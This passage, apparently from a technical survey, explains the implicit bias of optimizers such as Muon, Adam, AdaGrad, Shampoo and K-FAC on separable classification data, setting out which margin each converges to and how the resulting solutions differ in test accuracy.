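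Muon's approximate orthogonalization raises a similar problem. Implementations divide the momentum by its Frobenius norm plus a constant ε, typically 10⁻⁷. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that with a fixed number of orthogonalization rounds and a positive ε, Muon reaches the largest Frobenius margin, like gradient descent. Once the gradient is far smaller than ε, the singular values are all tiny when the rounds begin, so the rounds multiply them by nearly the same factor and barely change their ratios.

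The theorem requires a learning rate η below about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ with the default settings, data of length one, logistic loss and no momentum. But the weights also drifted toward the Frobenius solution in a simulation with η = 0.05 and ε = 10⁻³.

Setting ε to zero does not restore the spectral solution. If the data point is G, Jordan's five rounds still give the weaker direction the larger singular value, and the singular values have the same ratio at every step. The final weights therefore favor that direction and maximize neither margin. Wu and colleagues recovered the spectral margin by using the classical polynomial and increasing the number of rounds during training. Their schedule has 69 rounds at step one million.

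### Smooth homogeneous networks

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, February 2026) extended the theory beyond linear models. A network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. For example, a two-layer network without biases whose activation is the square of ReLU has degree 3. As in the linear case, once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the weights lowers the loss, and only the direction of the weights affects the predicted labels.

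Gronich and Vardi analyzed training in the limit of infinitely small steps, with these assumptions:

- The learning rate has an infinite sum and falls faster than t^(1/L − 1). For degree 3, this means faster than t^(−2/3), and a schedule of 1/t works for every degree.
- For Adam, the learning rate never increases, β₁ ≤ β₂, ε is zero, and no gradient entry is zero at the start.
- Muon uses exact polar factors. Its momentum can have any fixed decay rate.
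- The direction of the weights converges, and its margin is positive.

The learning rate must fall because momentum contains old gradients, which match the current one only if the gradient changes slowly relative to its size. Under these assumptions, Adam and Signum approach a direction that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions for maximizing the margin under the maximum norm. Muon does the same under the largest spectral norm of any layer. This result is weaker than the one for linear models because the margin problem is not convex for networks, so a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions need not have the largest margin.

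Gronich and Vardi's experiments matched the theory. They trained two-layer networks to classify 2,048 handwritten digits as even or odd, and stopped at a loss of 10⁻⁸. Normalized gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, Signum and Adam the largest margins under the maximum norm, and Muon the largest under the spectral norm. Networks with ordinary ReLU showed the same pattern, although for these networks the proof requires an extra assumption, which appeared to fail in these runs.

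### Different solutions and test accuracy

In the convergence bounds for smooth losses, the choice of norm affects how many steps a method needs, but here it affects which classifier the method converges to. The two solutions for x = (3, 1) classify the new point (−1, 2) differently, with a score of −1 under the weights (3, 1) and +1 under (1, 1). Both classify the training data perfectly, so only the new point's true label can show which one is right.

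The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that standard generalization bounds imply that a predictor with a large margin generalizes well. But each bound measures the margin in a particular norm and compares it with the size of the data in the dual norm, so the bounds do not settle in general which solution generalizes better. The margins of 4 and 3.16 in the table are measured in different norms, so the larger number does not mean a better margin.

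Comparing test accuracy requires an assumption about the data. Kim, Song and Yun (2026), in *From Geometry to Generalization*, modeled each class as a cloud around a random center, with equal variance in every direction. They proved that normalizing each class's row of the gradient leads to higher test accuracy than Adam, sign descent or Muon with exact polar factors. With this method, the rows of the weight matrix approach the directions of the class centers. Adam's rows approach the signs of the centers' coordinates, which are about 37 degrees away on average, and Muon equalizes the singular values of the matrix of centers.

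Row normalization uses no preconditioner, so in this model normalization alone beats both Adam and Muon. The theorem does not cover normalized gradient descent, which divides the whole matrix by a single norm. Adam can do better than row normalization if the variances of the centers and of the test noise differ across coordinates in nearly the same way. Applying the same random rotation to the centers and the noise makes row normalization better again, because Adam depends on the choice of axes.

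Fan and Szepesvári likewise note that Adam's late shift toward the Euclidean solution can raise or lower test accuracy, depending on the data.

### AdaGrad, Shampoo and K-FAC

AdaGrad's denominators stop growing because the gradients shrink quickly, and their final values depend on the early gradients. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) concludes that the limit direction therefore depends on the initial weights and the learning rate. *The Implicit Bias of AdaGrad on Separable Data* (2019) proves that with a small constant learning rate, the direction of the weights converges to that of the w that minimizes Σ s_i w_i² while keeping every score at least 1, where the s_i are the final denominators.

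The starting value of the sums of squares has a permanent effect on the solution. For the data point (3, 1), if the sums start at zero, the denominators are in the ratio 3 to 1 and the solution is (1, 1), the same as for sign descent. If both sums start at 1 and the gradients add 9 and 1 to them, the denominators are √10 and √2, and the solution points along (0.95, 0.71).

When Shampoo keeps no memory of past gradients, it is spectral descent, so the spectral-norm result applies. No published theorem appears to identify the solution when its preconditioners L and R accumulate past gradients. The original version uses sums, like AdaGrad, so its solution probably depends on the initialization too.

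The closest results for K-FAC concern the exact natural gradient, which K-FAC approximates. Kerekes, Mészáros and Huszár (2021), in *Depth Without the Magic*, proved that natural gradient descent with infinitely small steps makes the same predictions on the training data after any invertible linear transformation of the inputs. It therefore cannot maximize the margin under any fixed norm, since such a transformation can change which classifier has the largest margin.

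With more weights than examples, natural gradient descent moves each training output separately. If p is the probability that the model assigns to an example's correct label, the gradient with respect to that output has size 1 − p and the Fisher value is p(1 − p). The output therefore moves at speed 1/p, which approaches 1 for every example. All the outputs end up nearly equal in size, as in a least-squares fit to the labels, whereas a largest-margin solution typically depends only on the examples nearest the boundary.

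This can hurt test accuracy. On a problem with 1,000 features, of which 20 mattered, the natural gradient did no better than chance when there were fewer examples than features. Gradient descent reached up to 90 percent accuracy with a network whose structure favors sparse solutions.

K-FAC's approximation should lead to a different solution. For a linear classifier with one output, S is a single number. K-FAC without damping is then gradient descent on inputs rescaled so that their second-moment matrix is the identity, with a learning rate that grows as S shrinks. If A is invertible and η is small, K-FAC should therefore favor the classifier with the largest margin under the norm √(wᵀAw), which depends on the data. No published theorem appears to confirm this, even for linear classifiers.
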